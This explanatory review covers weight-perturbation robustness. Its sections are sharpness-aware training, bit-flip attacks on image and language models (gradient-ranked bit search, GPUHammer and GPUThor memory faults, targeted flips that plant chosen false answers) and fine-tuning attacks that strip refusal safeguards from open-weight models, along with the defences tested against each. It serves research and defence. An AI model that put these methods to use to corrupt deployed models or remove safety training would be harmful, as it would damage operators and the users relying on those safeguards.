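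In one experiment, four-layer networks were tested on MNIST with 200 steps of PGD on the weights, and accuracy was plotted against the size of the weight budget. The area under the curve for the best network was about twice that of an ordinary one. When the weights were stored with two bits each, the trained network lost about a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one.

For comparison, they tried the more obvious method of running PGD on the weights during training, which did not produce robust networks. A one-step version did help in Sun and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different networks and norms, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

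### Sharpness-aware minimization

Other researchers perturb the weights during training without expecting anyone to attack them. They hope to improve accuracy on new data. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

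$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\nu)$$

Suppose one set of weights has a training loss of 0.10, but the loss rises to 0.50 somewhere within distance ρ of those weights. Another set has a loss of 0.12, and the loss never exceeds 0.15 within the same distance. Ordinary training favors the first set, which is called a sharp minimum, while SAM favors the second, flatter one.

Each training step contains a one-step attack on the weights:

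1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights by ρ in the direction of g, to θ + ρg/‖g‖₂.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at this new point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step with the new gradient.

This needs two gradients per step, so SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Foret and colleagues therefore also trained the ordinary networks for twice as many passes through the data and used whichever score was better:

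| Network and training | CIFAR-10 error, ordinary | CIFAR-10 error, SAM | CIFAR-100 error, ordinary | CIFAR-100 error, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 200 passes | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1,800 passes, more varied images | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |

### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies the same idea to adversarial training, where the gap between training and test performance is much larger. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a CIFAR-10 network reached 84% robust accuracy on its training images after 200 passes but only 43% on test images. AWP trains the network against both kinds of attack at once:

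$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\nu\in V}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Each image gets its own δ, but the whole batch shares one ν. The trainer attacks the images with ten steps of PGD, takes one step on the weights to raise the batch's average loss, and computes the training gradient at the altered weights. The trainer then removes ν and continues from the resulting weights. This adds about 8% to training time.

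AWP helped most by preventing robust overfitting. Without AWP, accuracy under PGD peaked at 52.8% and fell to 44.4% by the end of training. With AWP, it peaked at 55.4% and ended at 54.7%.

AWP also improved accuracy under AutoAttack. For a network trained with TRADES, that accuracy rose from 53.08% to 56.17%, and normal accuracy rose slightly as well. For a network trained with extra photographs, accuracy under attack rose only from 59.53% to 60.05%. Extra data also narrows the gap between training and test performance, so AWP probably had less of that gap left to close.

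Random weight changes flattened the loss as much as adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) only when they were about 200 times as large (γ = 1 instead of 0.005). Changes of that size made the network so hard to train that its robust accuracy fell.

### Do flat minima explain the gains?

The usual explanation for both methods is that flat minima generalize better. Foret and colleagues support it with a theorem, which holds with high probability under some technical conditions:

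$$\text{loss on new data}\;\le\;\max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\nu)+h\!\left(\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

where L is the training loss and h is an increasing function. The AWP researchers found supporting evidence in adversarial training. As training continued past the point of best test robustness, the loss around the weights became sharper and the gap between training and test robustness widened. TRADES, early stopping and extra data all produced flatter minima and smaller gaps.

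The main objection is that rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any of the network's predictions, so absolute sharpness can't determine how well a network generalizes. Laurent Dinh and colleagues titled their 2017 paper *Sharp minima can generalize for deep nets* (cited in *1st-Order Magic*, 2024).

The theorem still holds despite this objection because it gives only an upper limit, and its second term grows with the size of the weights. But SAM's budget ρ is absolute, so its effect depends on how the network is scaled. A later variant, adaptive SAM, aims to remove this dependence. The AWP researchers avoided much of the problem by scaling their flatness measurements to the size of each filter, a group of weights within a layer.

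Some experimental results also fit poorly with the explanation that SAM works simply by minimizing sharpness. SAM's training step leaves out part of the exact gradient of its objective. Foret and colleagues restored the missing terms in an initial experiment, and the results got worse. If the explanation were right, the more accurate gradient should have helped.

SAM also worked better when each processor computed its own ν from its share of the batch than when all processors shared one. Each ν is then chosen for fewer examples, so it is no longer the worst case over the whole training set that appears in the theorem. Foret and colleagues treat this as a different kind of sharpness that may be more closely related to generalization.

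In the AWP experiments, the flattest network was not the most robust. Early stopping gave the flattest minimum and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but the network had not learned to resist attacks well enough on its training images. Raising γ to 0.02 also flattened the loss but reduced robust accuracy on both training and test images. The researchers conclude that flatness narrows the gap, but improves test robustness only if training robustness stays high.

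SAM and AWP clearly improve results on these benchmarks, and flatness is a reasonable partial explanation. The evidence that flatness causes the improvement is weaker, because most of it is correlational and depends on how one measures flatness.

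## How much damage can a few flipped bits do?

A computer stores each weight as a short string of bits, and a fault in its memory can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A budget for this kind of attack limits the number of flipped bits. If θ and θ′ are the stored weights before and after the attack, the limit is

$$\text{number of bits in which }\theta\text{ and }\theta'\text{ differ}\;\le\;k$$

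A limit on the number of flipped bits allows very different changes from the norm budgets of the previous section. Sun and colleagues changed every weight of ResNet-34 by 0.001. Doing this with bit flips would mean flipping bits in more than 20 million weights, so a budget of ten flips rules it out. But a single flip can make one weight 65,536 times as large, which no small ε would permit.

### Number formats

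A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, several exponent bits and several fraction bits. The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits and stores the exponent with 15 added, so the stored value is never negative. The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 1.5 × 2¹⁵, which is 49,152.

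The 32-bit format FP32 has eight exponent bits and adds 127 to the exponent before storing it. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.75 raises the stored exponent from 126 to 254, and the number becomes 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, or about 2.6 × 10³⁸. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, also has eight exponent bits, and the same flip turns 0.75 into the same number.

Many deployed networks store most of their weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory. Each weight is then a whole number q multiplied by a step size that many weights share. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, give the formula for q in terms of its bits b₀ to b₇:

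$$q=-128\,b_7+\sum_{k=0}^{6}2^k\,b_k$$

Flipping b₇ shifts the weight by 128 steps. The step size is normally the largest weight in the group divided by 127, so even the worst flip changes a weight by only about the size of that largest weight. For a weight of 0.75, the formats compare as follows:

| Flipped bit | FP16 | FP32 | INT8, step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit | 0.7505 | 0.75000006 | 0.74 |
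| Sign bit | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.53 |
| Top exponent bit | 49,152 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | No exponent |

In FP32, numbers from 1 up to but not including 2 have a stored exponent of 127, or 01111111, so flipping its top bit turns all eight bits into ones. The format reserves that pattern for infinity and "not a number". Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, give about 3.1 × 10³⁸ as the result for 1.5, but the correct result is "not a number". Such values can make a program stop with an error, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to prefer smaller changes.

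### How gradients rank the bits

Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues introduced the standard search method, progressive bit search, in 2019. It uses the same linear approximation as the norm-bounded weight attacks, estimating each flip's effect on the loss by multiplying the change in the weight by its gradient. Suppose the INT8 weight in the table has a gradient of −0.1. Flipping its sign bit changes it by −1.28 and would raise the loss by about 0.13, while flipping its lowest bit would raise the loss by only 0.001. The attacker ranks the bits this way, tries the most promising flips on the network, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and recomputes the gradients before choosing the next. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that 13 flips chosen by progressive bit search reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

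In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) looked for a single bit flip that would ruin a language model. They considered only flips that keep a weight within the original range of its layer, and scored each weight by the size of its gradient times the largest change such a flip could make. The score doesn't indicate whether the flip raises or lowers the loss, so they tested the 100 highest-scoring candidates on the model.

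The search also avoids scoring most weights. It goes through each layer's weights from largest gradient to smallest, and leaves the layer once the gradient times the width of the layer's range falls below the hundredth-best score so far. It can stop there because no permitted change exceeds that width. For Qwen3-14B, it scored 15,569 of the 14.8 billion weights.

The usefulness of a ranking varies a lot between models. Wang and colleagues took the first 64 bits that progressive bit search chose for each of several INT8 models and flipped them one at a time. On Llama-2-7B, 60 of the 64 flips removed less than a tenth of the model's accuracy, while on Mistral-7B, 44 removed half or more. The test puts the method at a slight disadvantage, because the method chooses each later bit for a model that the earlier flips have already damaged. Another search, AttentionBreaker, found 62 flips that removed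 at least half of Mistral-7B's accuracy, but none that removed even a tenth of Gemma-2-2B's. Progressive bit search did find three flips that removed half or more of Gemma's accuracy.

### Chosen and random flips

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) compared chosen bit flips with random ones in INT8 language models. It counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary text rose above 100. In the random test, each bit in the main weight matrices of Qwen2.5-7B was flipped with a probability of 0.03%, or about 15.7 million flips per trial, and the model collapsed in only 3.4% of 1,000 trials. When gradients guided the choice of bits, between 2 and 18 flips were enough to collapse each of eight models.

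If a single critical bit were enough to cause a collapse, the 3.4% rate would mean that roughly 115 of the 52 billion bits are critical. Liu and Chen explain why such bits exist. Changing a weight by ΔW changes the layer's output by x·ΔW, where x is the signal that the weight multiplies. Most signals in a language model are small, but a few are consistently very large. In one layer of a small model, one signal reached about 6 while the signals around it mostly stayed within 0.2, so the same flip could do 30 times as much damage there. In Qwen2.5-7B, flipping the sign bit of one weight that multiplies its layer's largest signal raised perplexity from 6.13 to about 428,000.

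Another weak point of INT8 networks is the small share of parameters they usually keep in 32-bit formats for accuracy, such as the constants (biases) that image networks add to each unit's sum. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that one random flip among these parameters lowered ResNet18's accuracy by a median of 75 points, compared with zero for a random flip among the INT8 weights. The INT8 weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six image networks they tested, so flips spread evenly over a network nearly always land where they do little harm.

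The CoarseHammer attack flips random bits within the 32-bit parameters. When every attempted flip succeeded, it reduced ten image and language models to random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. INT8 storage therefore protects a network well against random faults, but not against an attacker who can target its 32-bit parameters.

### Accuracy before and after

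The results below come from 2025 and 2026. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) and Abumandour and colleagues flipped bits in real memory chips, while Guo and colleagues studied which flips would do the most damage. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Study | Model and test | Format | Flips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | ResNet50, ImageNet | FP16 | 1 | 80.3% | 0.1% |
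| *GPUHammer* | AlexNet, ImageNet | FP16 | 1 | 56.7% | 0.1% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | INT8, 32-bit biases | About 10 | 96.1% | 13.4% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 8-bit weights, 32-bit normalization | About 129 | 62.2% | 25.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | BF16 | 1 | 77% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | INT8 | 1 | 79% | 8% |
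| Guo and colleagues | Gemma3-12B, MMLU | INT8 | 5 | 64% | 4% |

Several of these figures are best cases for the attacker. The GPUHammer results are the worst damage in 50 attempts per network. The results for Qwen and Gemma are the attacker's best of three runs, measured on 100 questions. A score of 0% is far below guessing, which probably means the model no longer produced answers in the required form. The 129 flips in Llama, however, are the average number achieved, and fewer would have been enough.

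Other attackers want the model to keep working. In *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), fewer than 50 flips made language models give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, with little effect on unrelated questions. In *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the success rate against an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B came close to its maximum at around 40 flips. *Groundhog* attacks models in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Flipping bits in the router suppressed the subnetworks that normally end a reply, so the model kept generating text that the customer had to pay for. An ordinary accuracy test could miss all of these changes.

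### Which flips can happen in real memory?

Only some memory cells are prone to faults, and each of them tends to change in one direction, so an attacker can't choose bits as freely as a count of flips implies. *GPUHammer* found eight such bits in the part of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card that it tested. The attack had to place a network's weights where flipping one of those bits would do damage.

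The researchers tried four of the eight bits on five image networks. Two lined up with the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight and reduced every network to about 0.1% accuracy. The other two lined up with fraction bits, and no network lost more than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. For one of the damaging bits, eight attempts at different positions were enough, on average, to remove over 99% of a network's accuracy. None of the eight bits lined up with the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, although the researchers expect a longer search would find one that does.

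Attacks that need an exact list of bits are much harder to carry out. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for memory in which one bit in 100 million is prone to flip, when the attacker has checked one gibibyte of it:

| What the attack needs | Chance that the memory allows it |
|---|---|
| Any bit of the 32-bit parameters | At least 94.8% |
| One particular bit | 0.26% |
| 28 particular bits | About 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ |

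An attack with a budget of 24 unspecified flips may therefore be more realistic than one with two exact flips. The odds also depend on the hardware. On the researchers' server, bits prone to flipping were about 3,700 times as common as in this calculation.

### What access does the attacker need?

The attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the model, so someone who can only send prompts can't carry out these attacks. In the GPUHammer attack, the attacker's program and the model's program took turns on one graphics card and stored data in the same bank of its memory. The attacker's program needed only ordinary user rights. Some NVIDIA cards can divide their memory between customers, which prevents one customer from attacking another this way. The confidential-computing mode also prevents this by giving one customer the whole card.

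A gradient search also requires the weights, which anyone can download for an open model. The deployed model need not be identical to the public one. Wang and colleagues used AttentionBreaker to choose 64 bits in Llama-2-7B, then flipped the bits at the same positions in three image-and-text models built from it. Each flip reduced those models' accuracy by at least half. CoarseHammer needs only the network's architecture, and GPUHammer used trial and error instead of a gradient search.

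### Error-correcting memory

The most direct defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits alongside the data. On the A6000, ECC can correct one flipped bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two, but three can get past it. ECC stops the GPUHammer attack. The GPUHammer paper reports that ECC takes up about 6.5% of the card's memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%.

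In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then caused far more flips. On four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. They also attacked four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on, for about a day each. This produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent error, in which ECC treated three flips as one and changed a fourth bit that had been correct.

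So ECC turned nearly all the multiple-bit errors into crashes. A detected error stops every program on the card, and the attack caused one about every hour on average. Only a silent error could damage a model without causing a crash, and it would have to hit an important weight.

The risk to the whole computer is more serious. *GPUThor* used both kinds of error to give an ordinary program full control of the host machine while ECC was on. An attacker with that control could replace all the weights, so robustness to ten flips would no longer protect the model.

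They caused no flips on the cards they tested with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), Nvidia still recommends ECC, along with memory isolation, monitoring of error counts and restrictions on untrusted programs. Stronger codes could correct more flips, but *BARE-AI* (2026) notes that they take more chip area and power and add more delay. *SANAI* (2026) avoids using extra memory for the check bits by hiding them inside the weights.

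### Checks, range limits and rotation

Software can check the weights while the model runs. RADAR, for example, keeps a short signature for each group of weights and disables any group that no longer matches its signature. In Liu and Chen's tests, RADAR delayed the collapse of several models under chosen flips, but all eight still collapsed within 100 flips. Under millions of random flips, it disabled so many groups that the models failed in every trial. Many checks cover only the INT8 weights, so they miss attacks on the 32-bit parameters.

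Range limits cut off any signal larger than those seen in normal use. Abumandour and colleagues added these limits to six image networks, and the CoarseHammer attack succeeded as often as it did without them. INT8 networks already cut off their signals at nearly the same values. A flipped bias pushes a signal to the end of its allowed range for every image, and the limit leaves it there.

The same researchers tested Aegis, a defence that adds extra classifiers inside the network and picks one at random to answer each input. Aegis had forced progressive bit search to use up to 38 times as many flips. Against CoarseHammer on ResNet18, it raised the median number of flips needed only from four to six, because most of the targeted parameters affect nearly all of the classifiers. As with defences against input attacks, the gain against one attack was a poor predictor of the gain against another.

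Liu and Chen instead tried to remove the critical bits. They multiply the signals X by an orthogonal matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose, which leaves the result unchanged except for rounding:

$$XW=(XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

A suitable Q spreads each large signal over many positions. A signal of 64 spread evenly over 4,096 positions contributes 1 to each, so no single weight multiplies the full 64. With this defence, six of the eight models withstood 100 chosen flips, and the other two collapsed after 79 and 99. But the test allowed flips only in the main weight matrices, so it doesn't show whether the defence protects the 32-bit parameters that CoarseHammer attacks.

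These methods and two others had the following costs:

| Defence | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| ECC on an A6000 | 6.5% of memory, 3–10% slower |
| Rotation | 0.1–0.6% more storage, 5–14% slower to process a prompt, 0.5–10% slower to write each token |
| Comparing the output for a fixed test input with a stored one (LM-Fix) | Up to 5% of memory |
| Separate memory regions for each program (Citadel) | 7.2% of memory on average |

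### Recovery

The simplest repair is to reload the weights from a trusted copy. Karamat and colleagues point out that this can be slow for a large model and that the saved copy may also be damaged. If a clean copy is available, their method runs it and the damaged model, finds the block of layers where the internal signals first differ, and compares only the weights in that block.

Without a clean copy, the operator can look for damage by scaling each block's contribution to between 0.6 and 1.4 times its normal strength and measuring how much the loss changes. The loss tends to change much more when the scaled block is damaged. Reducing that block's contribution can restore much of the model's performance, but it doesn't correct the wrong weights.

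## What does it mean to withstand a given number of fine-tuning steps?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own. Companies do this routinely to adapt a model to a task, but it can also remove safeguards, such as the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer can't monitor this training or recall the downloaded copies. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model with public weights keeps its safeguards when someone fine-tunes or edits it.

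Researchers usually express tamper resistance as a number of gradient steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the defender's goal as raising the number of steps an attacker needs to make the model harmful without ruining its other abilities. The attacker has to preserve those abilities because a broken model is of no use to them.

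A budget of fine-tuning steps has a definite meaning only if the data, batch size and learning rate are also specified. In each step, the attacker computes the average gradient over a batch of examples and moves the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. Covering 6,400 examples takes 100 steps with 64 examples per batch, but 6,400 steps with one example per batch.

### Steps and distance

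The simplest case is an attacker who uses only the sign of the gradient, as in PGD. Every weight then moves by η at each step, or stays put if its gradient is zero. After T steps,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|_\infty\le\eta T$$

At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move at most 0.01 in 1,000 steps. It moves that far only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the signs were random, it would typically end up about 0.00001 × √1000, or 0.0003, from where it started.

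A limit on both the number of steps and the learning rate therefore implies an ℓ∞ weight budget. A model that withstood all changes of up to 0.01 in every weight would withstand this attacker, whatever the training data.

Withstanding 1,000 fine-tuning steps doesn't show that a model withstands every weight change within the distance those steps can cover. An attacker with a distance budget of 0.01 can take a million steps of 0.00000001, use PGD with larger steps, or edit the weights directly without any training. Also, 1,000 steps on a given set of examples reach very few of the points within that distance, so a model that survives at all of those points may still fail at others that are just as close.

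Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights by η times the gradient itself, so the distance depends on how steep the loss is along the way:

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|_2\le\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|_2$$

Here g_t is the gradient at step t. The number of steps and the learning rate no longer limit the distance by themselves, because one very large gradient could move the weights a long way. Many training programs prevent this by shrinking any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit C, which caps the distance at ηTC. With C = 1 and the same 1,000 steps, the ℓ2 distance over all the weights is at most 0.01, whereas sign updates could move a model with 7 billion weights by up to 837. The same learning rate can therefore allow very different distances under different update rules. Most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Its steps are usually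 about η per weight or smaller, so the sign rule is the better guide to how far Adam can move the weights.

Distance also affects how many steps an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues start from a classical result for an accelerated form of gradient descent. If the loss is convex and the best weights are a distance d away, the number of steps that is sure to bring the loss within τ of its minimum is about

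$$d\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\tau}}$$

where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Twice the distance means twice as many steps, and so does four times the curvature, because a sharply curved loss forces the attacker to use a smaller learning rate. A defender could try to increase either quantity. Rosati and colleagues consider distance unpromising, since a pretrained model is already close to weights that suit most tasks.

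### Training against simulated steps

Tamper-resistance training adapts adversarial training to this threat. Let A_K(θ) be the weights that result when an attacker starts from θ and takes K fine-tuning steps. The defender looks for weights that are still safe after those steps and useful before them:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{safe}}\left(A_K(\theta)\right)+\lambda\,L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

TAR, a method by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender simulates an attack on a copy of the model. In the outer loop, the defender measures how unsafe the attacked copy is and adjusts the original weights to reduce the damage. One published recipe simulates 64 steps for each adjustment, so longer simulations take a lot of compute.

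The objective doesn't cover attacks longer than the K simulated steps. Suppose an attacker moves one weight by 0.001 per step, and the model becomes harmful once that weight has moved by 0.05. A defender who simulates 64 steps will see the attack succeed and might train the model until the threshold is 0.07. The simulated attack then always fails, so further training doesn't raise the threshold. A real attacker still succeeds after 70 steps, or after 7 steps at ten times the learning rate.

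*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that reduces the compute needed to simulate longer attacks. The defender simulates an attack of 300 steps and records the total change δ to the weights θ. For the next 1,000 training steps, the defender reuses this δ and trains the model to give safe answers both at θ and at θ + δ. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 simulated steps, whereas running a new simulation for every training step would take 4.5 million.

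The paper also analyses the error in the defender's gradient when the real attacker takes T steps and the defender simulates only K of them. If η is small enough, the relative error is at most about

$$\eta\left(M_-\,T+M_+\,G\,(T-K)\right)$$

M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and the defender's losses change, respectively, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. The second term grows with the gap between the real and the simulated attack. The first term remains even when K = T, because the defender treats δ as fixed, although changing the starting weights would change the attacker's path. This is only an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that protection must fail after a particular step.

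In the experiments, protection was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and then levelled off. The standard test attack took 2,000 steps, so the protection extended well past the simulated budget. The researchers suggest that it levelled off because the real attacker's data differed from the simulated attacker's, so the two attacks followed different paths.

The other results support this explanation. On one set of harmful requests, the model trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18% after the attack, compared with 56% for the model given ordinary safety training. When the attacker's examples came from a second source, the figures were 37% and 70%. With a third source they were 71% and 76%, so most of PATCHER's benefit disappeared even though the number of steps was the same.

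The size of the benefit also depends on which language model judges the answers. The main judge rated about 21% of answers harmful with PATCHER and 51% with ordinary training, averaged over three sets of requests. Four other judges also ranked PATCHER first, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points, with averages of 10% to 17% against 14% to 22%.

### Removing the knowledge before training

Safety training usually teaches a model not to reveal its harmful knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, which would explain why a little fine-tuning can undo the training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

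Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strong version removed all flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. On a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

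They then fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the internal signals harmful text produces. Steps on different kinds of data are therefore not equivalent. Harmless text can be enough to uncover knowledge a model still has, but an attacker on a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge in the training data.

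To put the 10,000 steps in context, O'Brien and colleagues list the largest fine-tuning attacks in ten earlier works on biology knowledge. Four of these works tested no more than 20 steps, and only four tested 1,000 or more. The longest attack, by Łucki and colleagues in 2024, took 3,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with up to 500 steps, and Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested safeguards with up to 1,000 in 2024. The order changes when batch size is included:

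| Work | Most steps | Largest batch | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The last column is an upper limit for the earlier works, because their longest run and their largest batch may come from different experiments. The test of filtering ran for 20 times as many steps as the test of TAR, but it may have processed only 2.5 times as many examples.

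The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text, than for precise facts that appear in few documents. The models were small, were not trained as chat assistants, and were tested only on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to recover more of the missing knowledge.

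### The same models at other learning rates

Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate and counted the steps until a model scored above 60% on a biology test, with a cap of 510. The learning rates below are multiples of the lowest one they used, and the step counts are averages of three runs:

| Learning rate | Undefended model | TAR | TAR, steps × rate | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
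| 1 | 93 | Over 510 | Over 510 | Not reported |
| 5 | 30 | 126 | 630 | Not reported |
| 10 | 20 | 66 | 660 | Over 510 |
| 30 | 10 | 66 | 1,980 | 126 |

A tester who used only the lowest rate would have reported that TAR withstood the attack. At ten times that rate, TAR failed after 66 steps. The undefended model failed after 20, so the attack needed about three times as many steps against TAR.

The fourth column is proportional to the distance limit ηT. At the two middle rates, TAR failed after nearly the same product of steps and rate. The run at the lowest rate stopped at a product of 510, before it could have covered that distance, so the cap may partly explain why it failed to break the model. It isn't the full explanation, since the model's score had risen only from 29% to 31% by then. The filtered model doesn't fit the pattern. It failed at a product of 3,780 but survived one of 5,100,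 so the size of the individual steps must also matter.

Differences between the tests may partly explain why the filtered model failed after 126 steps but resisted 10,000 in the original study. O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 public questions without seeing the question, and they removed these from their own test. A model that had learned only such shortcuts could score about 49% on the full set by answering those 405 correctly and guessing the rest. That is short of 60%, so shortcuts probably don't explain the whole result. The learning rate and the training examples may explain the rest.

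Rosati and colleagues also built a defence that alters the weights without noticeably changing the model's answers. It relies on the fact that a network can be rescaled without changing its outputs, which also makes absolute weight budgets hard to interpret. Fine-tuning the altered model at the usual learning rates made it break down instead of becoming harmful. But they also proved that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of defences that work only by slowing training, including theirs. The attacker has to make the model larger, which takes resources in proportion to the model's size. Such a defence can still prevent accidental damage and stop unskilled attackers, but withstanding many steps of one training method gives no security against an attacker who changes the method.

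### Sweeping the attacker's settings

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights and nine tampering threats. Most of the threats involve fine-tuning, some of it on harmless data, and one alters a model's internal signals while it runs. For nearly every pair of model and threat, they searched for the attacker's best settings over 40 trials. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. They counted an attack only if the model kept most of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

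In the February 2026 version, at least one attack raised the harmfulness of every model above 0.68. In a later version with stronger attacks, the figure was above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, and the search changed how good these defences looked:

- Triplet, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, lowered the average harmfulness over the malicious attacks from 0.77 to about 0.52. It lowered the score under the worst attack by only 0.01.
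- TAR lowered the worst score by 0.21, but the defended model scored about 16% on the general test before any attack, compared with 44% for the original.

An evaluation with one typical attack could easily have found Triplet effective. But a low average across attacks barely hinders an attacker who can try several and keep the best, though the search may take longer. TAR's result is harder to interpret, because a less capable model also gives less useful harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues found this effect in small undefended models, which refused about as often as larger ones after tampering but gave vaguer and less convincing answers.

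The requirement to preserve ability matters for the same reason. Without it, the search ranked attacks by harmfulness score alone and sometimes chose settings that destroyed the model's general ability. The attack with the highest harmfulness score on one defended model reduced that model's general test score from 40% to zero.

In the later version, most defences failed against attacks at full strength, but some helped against an attack capped at 64 steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) that found a similar gap between studies. Papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers report several hundred for the best defences.

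All 40 trials are part of the attacker's effort. If each trial takes 500 steps, the search takes a total of 20,000 steps, although the final model is only 500 steps from the original. A claim that a model "withstands 500 steps" could refer to a single run or to the whole search.

Even a thorough sweep of fine-tuning settings doesn't test other kinds of attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models that resist fine-tuning can still be vulnerable to attacks that use no fine-tuning.

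### Steps, tokens, money or time

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* can be described in several units. The number of operations below assumes the usual six per weight per token, and the rental cost assumes $3 per hour for each graphics processor:

| Unit | Size of the attack |
|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 10,000 |
| Tokens | 305 million |
| Arithmetic operations | About 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time on two graphics processors | 17 hours |
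| Rental cost | About $100 |

The number of steps is the least informative of these measures. An attacker can succeed with fewer steps by raising the learning rate or the batch size, and developers can't limit how much training someone does on their own computer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. The number of steps is still worth reporting, along with the other settings, so that other researchers can repeat the test.

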